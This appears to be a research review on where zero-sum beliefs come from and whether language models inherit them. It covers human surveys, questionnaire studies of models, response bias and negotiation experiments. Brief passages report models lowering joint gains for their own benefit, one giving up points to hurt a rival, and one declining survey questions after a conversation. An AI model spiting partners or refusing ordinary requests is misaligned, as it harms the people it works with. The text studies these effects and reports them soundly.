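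People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. Chinoy and colleagues therefore combined the four answers into an index from 0 to 1, weighting them to best capture the differences between people. The index accounts for more than half of the variation in the four answers. This fits the earlier evidence that people have a general zero-sum outlook but apply it selectively.

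People with high zero-sum scores were more in favour of redistributing income and of affirmative action, but also of restricting immigration, a combination of opinions that is unusual in politics. The highest scorers among Republicans were the most willing to support redistribution, and the highest scorers among Democrats were the most opposed to immigration. These links shrank by about half when the researchers left out the statement closest to each policy. Self-interest doesn't explain them, since the link with support for redistribution was stronger among people with high incomes than among the poorest.

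Respondents also described their parents and grandparents, including where they grew up and how their household income compared with other families' at the time. The table shows how the index differed with family history, after controlling for age, education, party and other characteristics. The last column divides each difference by the index's standard deviation, which is about 0.21.

| Family history | Difference in index | In standard deviations |
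|---|---|---|
| One step up in relative income from parents to respondent | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Respondent born abroad | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Respondent born in the US, parent born abroad | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| Enslaved ancestor reported, Black respondents | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Enslaved ancestor reported, White respondents | +0.14 | +0.68 |

A step here is one place on a five-point scale from "far below average" to "far above average". People whose families had risen held less zero-sum views, and rises between earlier generations mattered about as much as the latest one. People whose families had fallen did not hold clearly more zero-sum views. Chinoy and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry, which counts somewhat against the simple idea that people generalise from whatever happened to their family.

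Place mattered too, although less. People whose grandparents grew up in counties with many immigrants between 1860 and 1920 had slightly less zero-sum views, even after accounting for immigrants in their own families. There was no such link for the counties where respondents themselves grew up. This suggests that grandparents formed a view from what they saw around them and that their families passed it down. With slavery, however, respondents' own childhood counties were linked to their views. Those who grew up in a county where half the population was enslaved in 1860 scored about 0.02 higher on the zero-sum index than those from a county where no one was.

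Americans born in the 1940s and 1950s grew up while the incomes of the poorer half of the population were rising fast, and they have less zero-sum views than Americans born since 1970. Age alone could explain that difference, so Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which covers countries that grew at different times. People whose country grew faster during their first 20 years gave less zero-sum answers than people of the same age elsewhere. But the effect is small. Even a huge difference in growth, five percentage points a year for 20 years, goes with a difference of less than a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale.

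*How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), a summary from the American Economic Association, which published the study, attributes the age pattern to economic growth during childhood rather than to age itself. This overstates the evidence, because the researchers showed that growth matters when age is held constant, which doesn't rule out the effect of age that Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz found.

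All of this evidence is correlational. Families that rose may already have differed in ways that also affect what their children believe. Respondents also reported their own family histories, and people with zero-sum views may remember their family's past more bleakly. The researchers checked the income reports against parents' and grandparents' occupations, and upward mobility was still associated with less zero-sum views. The reports of enslavement are harder to check. Among Black respondents, 44% didn't know whether any ancestor had been enslaved, and the main analysis counts them as having no enslaved ancestors.

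Some respondents also seem to have answered carelessly. In the later survey waves, nearly 5% said that the wartime internment of Japanese Americans applied to their ancestors, though people of Japanese descent make up less than 1% of the US population. A habit of saying yes to everything would raise both the reported suffering and the zero-sum score. Chinoy and colleagues report that their core results hold among the most attentive respondents and with statements worded to guard against this habit, so it can't fully explain those results. But it is still a reason to doubt the very large figure for White respondents, only 6% of whom reported an enslaved ancestor.

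The international evidence also has a weakness. The cross-country findings on unemployment, generations and childhood growth all rest on the single World Values Survey question. Among the 8,801 US respondents who also answered that question, answers correlated only 0.18 with the four-statement index.

### Evolved intuitions about trade

Experience can't be the whole explanation, because people also misjudge purchases in which neither side gives up anything it values more than what it gets. *Folk-economic beliefs* (Boyer and Petersen, 2017) traces such errors to intuitions that evolved when humans lived in small groups. It proposes that people have largely automatic mental systems for spotting freeloaders, recognising ownership and tracking alliances, among other tasks, and that news about a modern economy triggers these systems. When people hear that a foreign country is selling more than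 it buys, they react as if a rival group were taking their own group's supplies, so trade feels zero-sum.

The psychologist Samuel Johnson, who worked on the study of everyday exchanges such as Sally's purchase of a shirt from Tony, tested this account against his own results. Johnson (2018), in *Why Do People Believe in a Zero-Sum Economy?*, makes four objections:

1. If the intuition concerns rival groups, it should apply to trade between countries. But people also think Arizona loses when its residents buy shoes from Iowa, although less than when they buy them from Thailand.
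2. It shouldn't apply to two individuals in the same country, but people think Sally loses by buying Tony's shirt. They think so no more strongly when the seller is foreign.
3. Early humans had no money, so evolved intuitions should value a useful shirt above pieces of paper. People do the opposite and think that whoever ends up with the money has won.
4. Swapping goods is much older than buying them, so swaps should be the easiest exchanges to understand. Yet people often judge that a swap leaves both sides exactly where they were.

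Johnson accepts that rivalry between groups may make people dislike trade more, which would explain why trade with Thailand bothers them more than trade with Iowa. But he thinks, based on his exchange experiments, that the basic error of seeing trade as zero-sum more likely arises because people confuse money with wealth and don't consider why each side wanted the exchange.

Davidai and Tepper point out that an evolved tendency shared by all humans can't by itself explain why people differ, or why zero-sum beliefs about trade become more and less common over time. They still suggest that zero-sum thinking may be a default that evolved when resources were scarce, and that people fall back on it when they feel threatened, when things seem scarce, or when they don't think for long. For example, negotiators are more likely to see talks as zero-sum if they expect a competitive opponent, and less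 likely to if they have to explain their reasoning. The most reasonable reading of these findings seems to be that evolution may explain why zero-sum beliefs come easily, but experience and circumstances do more to explain who holds them and when.

### How the belief gets into text

Boyer and Petersen also explain why some beliefs spread. People more readily accept and repeat a claim that fits their intuitions, whether or not it's true. Acerbi and Sacco (2018), in *Folk-economic beliefs as "evidential fiction"*, add that these beliefs spread well because they work as stories. It's easier to tell a story about a family that loses its wages when cheap imports close a factory than about millions of shoppers who each save a few dollars, because the family's story has a main character and a villain. Acerbi and Sacco therefore doubt that facts alone will dislodge such beliefs, and recommend telling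 better stories about how economies work. They point out that Adam Smith's "invisible hand" was itself a powerful story. The tale of the two sisters and the orange shows that both sides can gain from a negotiation, so stories can spread positive-sum beliefs as well as zero-sum ones.

Davidai and Tepper hypothesize that people may also encounter zero-sum claims more often in conversation, the media and politics because these claims are shorter. For example, "imports hurt the economy" takes four words, while the case that imports leave consumers with more money to spend and invest takes several times as many. Chinoy and colleagues describe Donald Trump's rhetoric as very zero-sum, but that description is not based on a count of statements.

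Zero-sum assumptions in text would be hard to count. A search for phrases like "at the expense of" would also pick up economics textbooks that quote the fallacy to refute it, sports reports and accounts of real theft. A useful count would have to record whether the writer endorses the claim, attributes it to someone else or argues against it, and whether the situation really was zero-sum. An election is zero-sum, for example, so an accurate report of one is not evidence of bias.

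The distinction between endorsing and attributing matters because people often misjudge what others believe. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* finds that people overestimate how zero-sum others' beliefs are, and traces the mistake to thinking of others in the abstract, as purely self-interested agents. The mistake also affects behaviour, since participants who made it cooperated less in both abstract games and more everyday situations.

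The same mistake may make its way into writing, though these studies didn't test this. A great deal of text is about what other people want, including political commentary, office advice and fiction. Suppose that 30% of people hold some zero-sum belief, but people think 50% do. If half of the relevant text consists of writers giving their own views and the other half of writers describing everyone else's, the belief will appear in about 40% of it, even if every writer is sincere. A model that learned from this mixture could overstate the belief. The error should be largest when someone asks a model what a typical voter or a rival company thinks, because people themselves get that kind of question wrong.

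### Which causes could reach a model

A language model can't live through a recession or grow up in a family that is moving up, but it is trained on a vast amount of text by people who have. That text covers more booms and slumps than any one of them experienced. It doesn't necessarily lean towards zero-sum beliefs, because it includes writing by old people as well as young ones, and migrants' memoirs about families doing well without making anyone else poorer.

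Economics textbooks contain arguments against zero-sum beliefs. Davidai and Tepper report that people with formal training in economics are much less likely to see immigration as a threat to jobs or trade as a loss to the economy. Some of that difference may come from who chooses to study economics, but a course also gives students arguments they can use on new cases. Language models are trained on these textbooks too, but they may not apply the arguments unless asked. A model could explain why trade benefits both sides, then treat someone who spends $30 as $30 worse off, ignoring the value of what they bought.

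Johnson's two causes could pass to a model through text more easily than hardship could. In everyday English, people describe money as something they spend, lose or part with, and seldom mention that the shopper wanted the shirt. A model can learn those patterns without any intuition about money. Threat and haste have rough counterparts, because a user can describe a hostile opponent or demand an instant answer in a prompt. But zero-sum answers that appear only under such prompts are weak evidence that the model inherited a zero-sum default.

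A general zero-sum outlook is harder to explain, since a model learns from millions of writers who disagree. The model might still learn to connect zero-sum claims about trade with zero-sum claims about immigration, because someone who writes that imports make a country poorer may well write later in the same text that immigrants do too. If so, a zero-sum remark about one subject in a prompt should make the model more likely to give zero-sum answers about others.

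### Four predictions

If models inherit zero-sum assumptions from human text, base models should answer questionnaires about those assumptions roughly as people do. Assistants' answers are a poor test because post-training can hide or add opinions. A base model should match the pattern of human answers as well as their average, because a model that chose at random would average near the middle of the scale. For example, people in the US and Italy agree more with statements about the rich getting rich at others' expense than with statements that one person's success is another's failure, and a base model should do the same.

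The answers should also vary with language and culture. Average scores on the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale are higher in poorer countries, so text from those countries should on average produce more zero-sum answers. Changing the language of the prompt is only a crude test of this, because a language like Spanish is spoken in both rich and poor countries, and a model trained mostly on English may carry assumptions from English into its answers in other languages. A fairer test would compare models each trained mainly on text from a different place.

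If a model inherited its errors about exchanges from people, those errors should follow the human pattern too. Like the participants in the experiments by Johnson and colleagues, the model should be less likely to say that buyers benefit than that sellers do, rate swaps as having little benefit, and make fewer errors when given the reasons for an exchange. Poor arithmetic wouldn't explain the difference between buyers and sellers. A tendency to agree with whatever it reads might lead a model to endorse a zero-sum statement, but it wouldn't produce this pattern. A match would be strong evidence that the error came from people, provided that the test used new examples, since a model may have read the original ones, such as Sally and her shirt.

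Finally, a model trained on more zero-sum writing should become more zero-sum than an otherwise identical model trained on the same amount of neutral writing about the same subjects. The effect should extend to subjects that the added text never mentioned. Only this prediction tests the cause directly. A model could match people on the other three because its developers rewarded humanlike answers, or because the questions suggest the same mistakes to any reader. If large changes in the text didn't change the belief, that would be strong evidence against inheritance, even if the model's answers resembled people's.

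## What do models answer on belief questionnaires, and how far can the answers be trusted?

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would be to give language models the zero-sum questions that psychologists ask people. These include the eight-item Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale, the zero-sum mindset scale, the four statements that Chinoy and colleagues put to Americans, and the purchases and swaps that Johnson and colleagues asked people to judge. The test would be easy to run, since a model can rate eight statements in seconds. For now, the questionnaire evidence comes from surveys about other things.

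One of those surveys may already contain a relevant answer. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) cites a June 2026 analysis in which *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models. That survey normally includes the ten-point question about whether people can get rich only at others' expense. The headline was that AI models' values are very different from most people's, but that doesn't settle whether the models' answers to this question are more zero-sum or less.

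### Is the world a cut-throat place?

The study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues is the closest to a direct test. They gave eight models from six companies, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a short questionnaire called the Primals Inventory, which measures beliefs about what sort of place the world is. Each of the 18 items is a general statement, answered on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They sent every item as a separate request, so a model had no record of its earlier answers, and repeated the questionnaire ten times with each model. They compared the results with published scores from 5,171 adults.

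Some items are reversed, meaning that agreement lowers the score.

| Scale | A high score means | Items | Reversed items | Human average | Human standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The world is safe and cooperative | 6 | 3 | 2.88 | 0.91 |
| Enticing | The world is abundant and interesting | 7 | 3 | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| Alive | Events happen for a purpose | 5 | 1 | 3.01 | 1.15 |
| Good | The world is good overall | 15 of the above | 6 or 7 | 3.35 | 0.73 |

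As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four scales. The gap was smallest on Enticing and largest on Alive. The large gap on Alive is unsurprising, because that scale includes statements such as that the universe needs the respondent for something important. Claude Opus 5 scored close to the human average on Good, Safe and Enticing, while GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, had the lowest scores on Good and Safe.

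These results matter here because two items concern competition and abundance. One Safe item reads "Instead of being cooperative, the world is a cut-throat and competitive place", and one Enticing item reads "The world is an abundant place with tons and tons to offer". The results may suggest, but do not establish, that models' answers portray the world as more competitive than people's answers do, though almost as abundant.

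The scale scores can't support that conclusion. Lopez-Sola and colleagues report their results by scale, and the other five Safe items are about danger, harm, decline and how much of the world is good. A model could strongly disagree that the world is cut-throat, earning the full 5 points, but average 1.5 on the other five items and score about 2.1 on Safe. *PrimeX* (2025), a dataset of people's worldviews and opinions, describes low scorers on Safe as seeing a world of misery, decay, scarcity and brutality. Someone could believe all of that without thinking that one person's loss is another's gain, since an event like an earthquake makes the world more dangerous and leaves everybody worse off.

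Even the cut-throat item describes how people behave, which doesn't measure a zero-sum belief. People can behave ruthlessly in a prisoner's dilemma, where they would all do better by cooperating. Belief in abundance isn't the opposite of a zero-sum belief either, because a very large supply of resources can still be fixed.

The size of the gap also depends on which people the models are compared with. The 5,171 adults were volunteers, mostly English-speaking Americans. *PrimeX* puts the average American's Safe score at 2.5. If it uses the same scoring, that is almost 0.4 points lower than the average in the table.

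The same study included a second survey that covered competition more directly. It has 42 multiple-choice questions about human nature, truth, morality and society. One is about which mode of interaction between individuals and groups is most natural and effective, and the options are competition, which drives excellence and progress; cooperation, which produces the best outcomes; and disengagement. All eight models chose cooperation. They also all described political and economic systems as unfair.

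This is weak evidence against a zero-sum belief, because if cooperation produces better outcomes for everyone, the total isn't fixed. But the competition option isn't zero-sum either, since rivalry that leads to progress also increases the total. The survey has no human data for comparison, so nobody knows whether people would answer differently. Cooperation is also the answer one would expect from an assistant trained to be agreeable, regardless of how it behaves when it has to divide something.

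### Llama before and after post-training

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also came close to testing the prediction that a base model should answer roughly as people do, although they used the Primals Inventory rather than a zero-sum scale. They gave the questionnaire to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and to the assistant Meta made from it by post-training.

The base model scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive, and slightly below it on Enticing. The post-trained version scored significantly lower on the first three scales, below the human range on each, but the two versions didn't differ on Enticing. Taken at face value, this suggests that human text gave the model a humanlike outlook and that post-training made that outlook more negative.

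Lopez-Sola and colleagues think safety training may be responsible, because a model that has learned to look for possible harm in a wide range of requests may come to treat the world as less safe. They cite experiments by Junsol Kim and colleagues, who suppressed the internal signal behind refusals in smaller Llama and Gemma models and found that the models' answers to belief surveys moved closer to people's. The explanation is plausible, but it concerns danger, so it could account for a low Safe score without any change in how a model treats competition.

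The comparison also involves only one base model and one assistant. The statistical tests show that these two models answer differently, and repeating the questionnaire makes that more certain, but it can't show that post-training has the same effect on other models. Meta's post-training combined several methods, and it isn't clear which of them mattered. The base model also has no chat format, so the researchers gave it each item as a plain transcript of a user and an assistant, which could account for some of the difference.

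Random answering may also explain the base model's humanlike scores. In the study's charts, the human range extends one standard deviation either side of the average, from 1.97 to 3.79 for Safe, 1.86 to 4.16 for Alive, 2.62 to 4.08 for Good and 3.06 to 4.60 for Enticing. A model that picked its answers at random would average 2.5 on every scale, which is inside the human range for Safe and Alive, slightly below it for Good, and further below it for Enticing.

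This isn't far from what the base model did. It can't have answered purely at random, because it scored within the range on Good and only just missed it on Enticing. But its answers varied more between runs than the post-trained version's did, so the researchers gave it the questionnaire 20 times instead of ten. Any randomness pulls its scores towards 2.5. The post-trained version's low Safe score is harder to explain away, because half the items on the scale are reversed. To score below 1.97, a model has to agree that the world is dangerous and disagree that it is safe.

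In another model family, post-training moved questionnaire answers and behaviour in opposite directions. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes such as deference to authority and support for harsh punishment. It also compared the base version of Olmo 3, an open model, with three post-trained versions. On multiple-choice questionnaires, all three post-trained versions gave more authoritarian answers than the base model. But when asked for realistic pieces of political writing, they expressed authoritarian views less often than the base model.

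### Agreeing with a statement and with its opposite

*Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (2025) gave nine models a questionnaire about social attitudes, with answers from 1 to 5. All nine averaged above 4.2 on egalitarian statements and between 3.4 and 3.7 on statements in favour of hierarchy, so on average they agreed with both. A person who values both equality and a clear chain of command could answer this way, but so could someone who tends to agree with whatever they read.

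Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, argue that this kind of problem undermines most of what researchers have reported about models' personalities. They assume that an answer x to a statement has three parts:

x = m + k(t − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale and t is the respondent's true position on whatever the questionnaire measures. The value of k is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one. The remaining term, b, is response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the answer scale whatever the statement says. Because t pushes the answers to ordinary and reversed statements in opposite directions and b pushes them in the same direction, researchers can separate the two. If F is the average answer to ordinary statements and R the average answer to reversed ones,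 then

estimated position = m + (F − R)/2

estimated bias = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose three respondents rate two statements on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. The first statement is zero-sum, such as "One person's success is usually another's failure," and the second denies it.

| Respondent | Zero-sum statement | Its denial | Estimated belief | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
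| Agrees with everything | 6 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Disagrees with everything | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

On a questionnaire without reversed statements, the first two respondents would look the same, and the third would seem to reject zero-sum thinking.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-statement personality questionnaire to 56 post-trained models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For each of the five traits, between 40% and 60% of the statements are reversed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. People who agreed more with statements such as "I worry about things" tended to agree less with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". The correlations between people's answers to the two kinds of statement ran from −0.69 to −0.82 across the traits. Among the models, they ran from +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agreed more than other models with the ordinary statements also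 tended to agree more with the reversed ones.

The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is this correlation. For neuroticism, r was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models.

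The researchers then looked at 29 tests of personality and risk-taking, including behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The fewer reversed items a test had, the more consistent the models' answers appeared, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. On tests with few or no reversed items, the models reached reliability scores of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a sound test. On balanced tests, consistency fell to around zero. The zero-sum mindset scale has a reliability of 0.85 in people, but given these results, a similar figure for models would not show that they had a zero-sum mindset.

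Meyer and colleagues doubt that the bias comes from developers training models to be agreeable, because some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end. Negation doesn't seem to explain it either. Models handle negation badly, and many reversed statements contain a "not", but removing those statements from the personality questionnaire changed the correlations very little. The link between reversed items and consistency also persisted when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options or let the model see its earlier answers. More capable models did better but still showed the bias. On a common measure, bias averaged 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person's profile.

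### What response bias would do to a zero-sum score

The zero-sum questionnaires differ in how well they guard against this. Converting them all to a seven-point scale lets us compare how two respondents with no opinions would score.

| Questionnaire | Reversed items | Answers 6 to everything | Answers 2 to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a Zero-Sum Game | 0 of 8 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Zero-sum mindset | 2 of 7 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
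| A balanced scale | Half | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Bias alone could put two models four points apart on the first questionnaire, while young and old people in Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz's experiments differed by less than one point on the same scale. The four statements that Chinoy and colleagues combined into their index have the same weakness, because all four express zero-sum views. The World Values Survey question instead puts opposing statements at the two ends of its scale, but a model that favours high numbers would still lean towards whichever statement is at the high end. Researchers could check for this by swapping the two statements.

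The 81–90% figure measures only differences between models, a limit that the paper's title doesn't convey. A belief that all models held equally strongly wouldn't count towards it. If all 56 models rejected a zero-sum statement equally firmly, they would differ only because of bias and noise, and the calculation would attribute almost all of the difference to bias. The models' estimated positions did also cluster near the midpoint, which suggests that their answers depended only weakly on content. But a statement like "I like to go to parties" has no obvious right answer for a model, which may respond more consistently to a claim about whether trade makes countries poorer. The study covered only personality and risk-taking, so nobody has shown how large the bias would be on zero-sum items.

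The Primals Inventory results hold up fairly well against this criticism. Because half of the Safe items are reversed, a model that gave the same answer to everything would score exactly 2.5. That is about 0.4 points below the human average on Safe, but about a point or more below it on Enticing, where the human average is much higher. The actual models differed least from people on Enticing, so they must have been responding to what the items meant.

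Lopez-Sola and colleagues also reworded all 18 items and gave them to the eight models again. The scores changed by an average of 0.15 points, which is small next to the standard deviation of 0.91 among people on Safe, so the models were probably not just reproducing answers to statements they had seen in training. But the reworded items kept the same direction as the originals, so the check doesn't test for response bias. The close agreement between the ten runs doesn't rule out response bias either, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's biases are also stable.

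The text before the questionnaire affects the answers more than the wording does. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or an AI agent left its Primals scores unchanged, but a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care for all beings raised its Safe score by about 0.6 standard deviations. After two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages of open-ended conversation, scores rose on all four scales and moved closer to the human averages. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered all 42 questions of the second survey when given the survey alone, but declined all 42 after a similar conversation. The published scores describe a model at the start of a conversation, while many of the negotiations and team tasks that matter in practice come much later.

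### Stated altruism and chosen altruism

A questionnaire could measure something real about a model and still not predict its behavior. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared 24 models' questionnaire answers about altruism with their choices. Each model used a seven-point scale to rate its agreement with 15 statements about helping others. It also had to choose between a selfish and an unselfish option in 17 scenarios, three times each. In one scenario, a friend has $100 and can keep all of it or donate all of it. In another, someone competing for a promotion can share an insight or keep it private.

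On average, the models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic and picked the unselfish option 65.6% of the time. In 18 of the 24 models, the self-rating was more than five percentage points higher than the rate of unselfish choices, a pattern Andric calls a "virtue signaling gap". Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and unselfish choices in 56% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's self-rating of 81% was slightly lower than its 85% rate of unselfish choices.

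That name is too strong, because the two percentages measure different things. The first is the position of the model's average answer on an agreement scale, and the second is the share of scenarios it resolved unselfishly. Andric could have widened or closed the gap by choosing harder or easier scenarios. Response bias could also affect the first percentage. Andric describes reversing one statement in each group of five, so a model that strongly agreed with all 15 would average 5.8 out of 7 and appear to rate itself 80% altruistic. The actual average was only slightly lower.

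The correlation between self-ratings and choices is more informative, because it measures whether the models that claim to be more altruistic also choose more altruistically. It was 0.36, not statistically significant (p = 0.081). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one. With only 24 models, the study had a 71% chance of detecting even a true correlation of 0.50. Estimates from small samples can be unreliable. In Andric's pilot study of eight models, the correlation between a word-sorting measure of altruism and the models' choices was −0.63, but in the full study it was +0.22.

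Andric also had the model advise a friend in the scenarios, to discourage evasive answers. A model might recommend more caution with a friend's money than it would show with its own points in a game. The promotion scenario really is zero-sum if only one person can be promoted, so a model that advises keeping the insight private may have understood it correctly. The study gives a reason not to assume that questionnaire answers predict choices, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated, and it provides no direct evidence about zero-sum beliefs.

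### The case for asking anyway

Most researchers who give models questionnaires know about these problems. Einwiller and colleagues defend questionnaires because psychologists have spent decades working out what the items measure, whereas a new behavioural test lacks that history. They also argue that a questionnaire may bring out attitudes that safety training keeps out of a model's ordinary writing. Many of the scales they use contain statements in both directions, which they think avoids much of the bias. Meyer and colleagues would reply that few borrowed scales are fully balanced, and that partial balance removes only part of the bias, as the mindset scale shows.

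Einwiller and colleagues tested models with questionnaires, practical scenarios and realistic writing requests. They found substantial agreement with authoritarian statements in all 17 models, but much lower rates in the realistic writing. They suggest that the writing tasks may give a model fewer openings to express such views, or that developers may have trained it to avoid them there. In either case, the model could still have a hidden attitude. A third possibility is that the questionnaires overstated the attitude. The same three explanations could apply if a model agreed with zero-sum statements but then negotiated well.

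The best evidence for trusting questionnaires comes from experiments that change a model and check whether its answers and behaviour change together. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents about how people use chatbots. The documents covered the same tasks, but the users mostly wanted to help others in one set and to exploit them in another. The researchers then gave the trained models a 99-item version of the Primals Inventory.

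The models trained on the exploitative users scored lower on Good and Safe. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an Olmo model, the Safe scores were 1.4 after the exploitative documents and 2.5 after the helpful ones. The models' behaviour changed in the same direction. In a trust game, the model had $10 and could send some of it to a stranger, who would receive three times the amount and could return a share. The Olmo models sent an average of $1.1 after the exploitative documents and $3.4 after the helpful ones. If the questionnaire measured only response bias, its scores would be unlikely to track the training so closely, especially on a balanced scale like Safe.

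The match between what models report and how they act is far from perfect. The same Olmo models expected slightly more money back after training on the exploitative documents ($13.2) than after training on the helpful ones ($12.6), even though they sent much less. In the main experiment, which used Qwen3-32B, both kinds of training made the model send more money to strangers than it had before, although the exploitative documents had lowered the trust it reported on a questionnaire. Questionnaire scores seem more useful for comparing the effects of different training on the same model than for predicting how any particular model will act.

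### A questionnaire worth giving to models

Based on these findings, the missing test would need to pair each of the eight statements on the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale with one that denies it, so that agreement with everything cancels out. Like the reversed statements on the mindset scale, the added statements should deny that life is zero-sum without asserting that it is positive-sum. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier alternative that nobody has tried, which is to keep the statements and reverse the answer scale for half of them. Base models would need to be asked the same questions in the same format as their post-trained versions, with enough runs to show whether their answers differ from random ones.

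Judgements about specific exchanges, such as Sally's purchase of Tony's shirt, may work better than either. Each exchange produces two ratings on the same scale, so a model biased towards high numbers would raise both by about the same amount. Any difference between seller and buyer would still show. The bias would still distort a count of win-win answers, because a model that gave everyone +2 would get a perfect score.

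## How can a test tell a zero-sum belief from a competitive aim or a lack of skill?

Suppose two copies of a model play A and B in the earlier two-issue example and settle for the even split, which gives them 5 points each instead of 8. They may have assumed that their interests were opposed, but at least four other explanations fit the deal, and testing each one requires a different change to the experiment.

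| Why the model settles for less | Change to the experiment | Result that would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It assumes the interests are opposed | Ask it to estimate the other side's payoffs | It gives the other side its own payoffs, and correcting them leads to a better deal |
| It can't find the better deal | Show it both sides' payoffs and ask which deal has the highest total | It picks the wrong deal |
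| It wants to be ahead | Show it both sides' payoffs and offer a choice between 8–8 and 6–4 in its favour | It picks 6–4 |
| The prompt told it to win | Ask it to get a good result for its client instead | It starts to propose trades |
| It guards against exploitation | Give it a scripted partner that it knows to be honest | It reveals its priorities and trades |

Every version also needs a control in which the total is fixed because B has the same values as A. A model that behaves identically in both games isn't responding to what the other side wants. If a model looks for trades only in the game where they would increase the total, it is distinguishing between the two, regardless of its questionnaire answers.

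### Telling each side what the other wants

Researchers can ask a model to estimate the other side's payoffs, as they do with human negotiators. Telling the model the payoffs is a stronger test because it removes the false belief, so any remaining loss must have another cause.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Who Should Know What?*. Two copies of a model traded two resources, exchanging up to eight messages. Each copy knew how much of each resource the other held and preferred the one that the other had more of. Depending on the condition, each agent knew nothing about the other's values, knew which resource the other valued more, or knew the exact value the other placed on each unit. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own gains.

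Knowing which resource the other side values more should be enough to correct the fixed-pie assumption. Yet with that information, Claude Sonnet 5 agents achieved only 72.1% of the greatest possible joint gain. When they were given exact values, they achieved 85.6%, and both sides did better. Much of the earlier shortfall therefore came from not knowing how much to trade, rather than from assuming that their interests were opposed.

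GPT-6 Sol's results fell instead, from 97.7% to 90.8%. Its agents could clearly find good trades, but with exact values they could also see how to get more for themselves. In markets where the second speaker had the better opportunity to do this, it made an average of 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised its own gain but lowered the total, up from 0.63. Its gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while its partner's fell by 22.5%. This is ordinary self-interest, which the agents had been told to pursue, and it requires neither a zero-sum belief nor a competitive aim. A competitive aim would show in choices that leave the model itself worse off, as when a Qwen model in *neuralFOMO* (2025) gave up four of its own points to lower a rival's score.

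Erdogan and colleagues also scored the best offer anyone made separately from the final deal. Suppose that in the two-issue example someone proposes the 16-point trade but the talks end in an even split. The best offer scores 16/16, or 100%, and the final deal 10/16, or 62.5%. Someone found the trade, so the 37.5-point gap must come from what happened after the offer, such as a refusal, a counteroffer or a failure to see that the offer was good. If nobody proposes the trade, a false belief or a lack of skill could still explain the result.

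Showing a model the payoffs helps only if it understands them. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight models a comprehension test alongside the centipede game. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to take 75% of a shared pot, which ends the game, or pass and let the pot grow. Most models passed the test more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed less than 23% of the time. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B took the pot at most points in the game, as did Gemma 4 31B, which was not among the three that failed the test. All three models that took the pot looked self-interested, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B may not have understood the rules. The experiments in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) similarly separate competence from cooperation in teams.

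### Changing the role and the partner

The effect of rewording a model's role can depend on details that shouldn't matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that rescaling all the payoffs, which leaves the game unchanged in theory, altered how often five models cooperated. The effect of giving a model a persona also depended on the scale. A test that replaces "beat your opponent" with "represent your client" should therefore use several payoff scales. Otherwise, the researchers may credit the new role with an effect that appears at only one scale.

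Partners cause a similar problem, because two copies of a model influence each other. If one makes a greedy opening offer, the other may have good reason to be careful. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes experiments in which some partners follow fixed rules, so that every model faces the same behaviour. For the two-issue example, researchers could script a partner that truthfully states its values and accepts any deal worth at least 8 points to it. A model that knew this script would risk nothing by revealing its own values, so caution would be a poor explanation if it still didn't propose the trade.

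With a scripted partner, researchers can also tell when a model's suspicion is unfounded. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a model playing a repeated game against tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. In its written reasoning for round 17, the model first considered that the partner might be doing this, but soon turned to whether the partner was trying to punish or exploit it, and it defected. This is one round of one game, but it shows how a wrong guess about the partner can lead to defection without any mistake about the payoffs.

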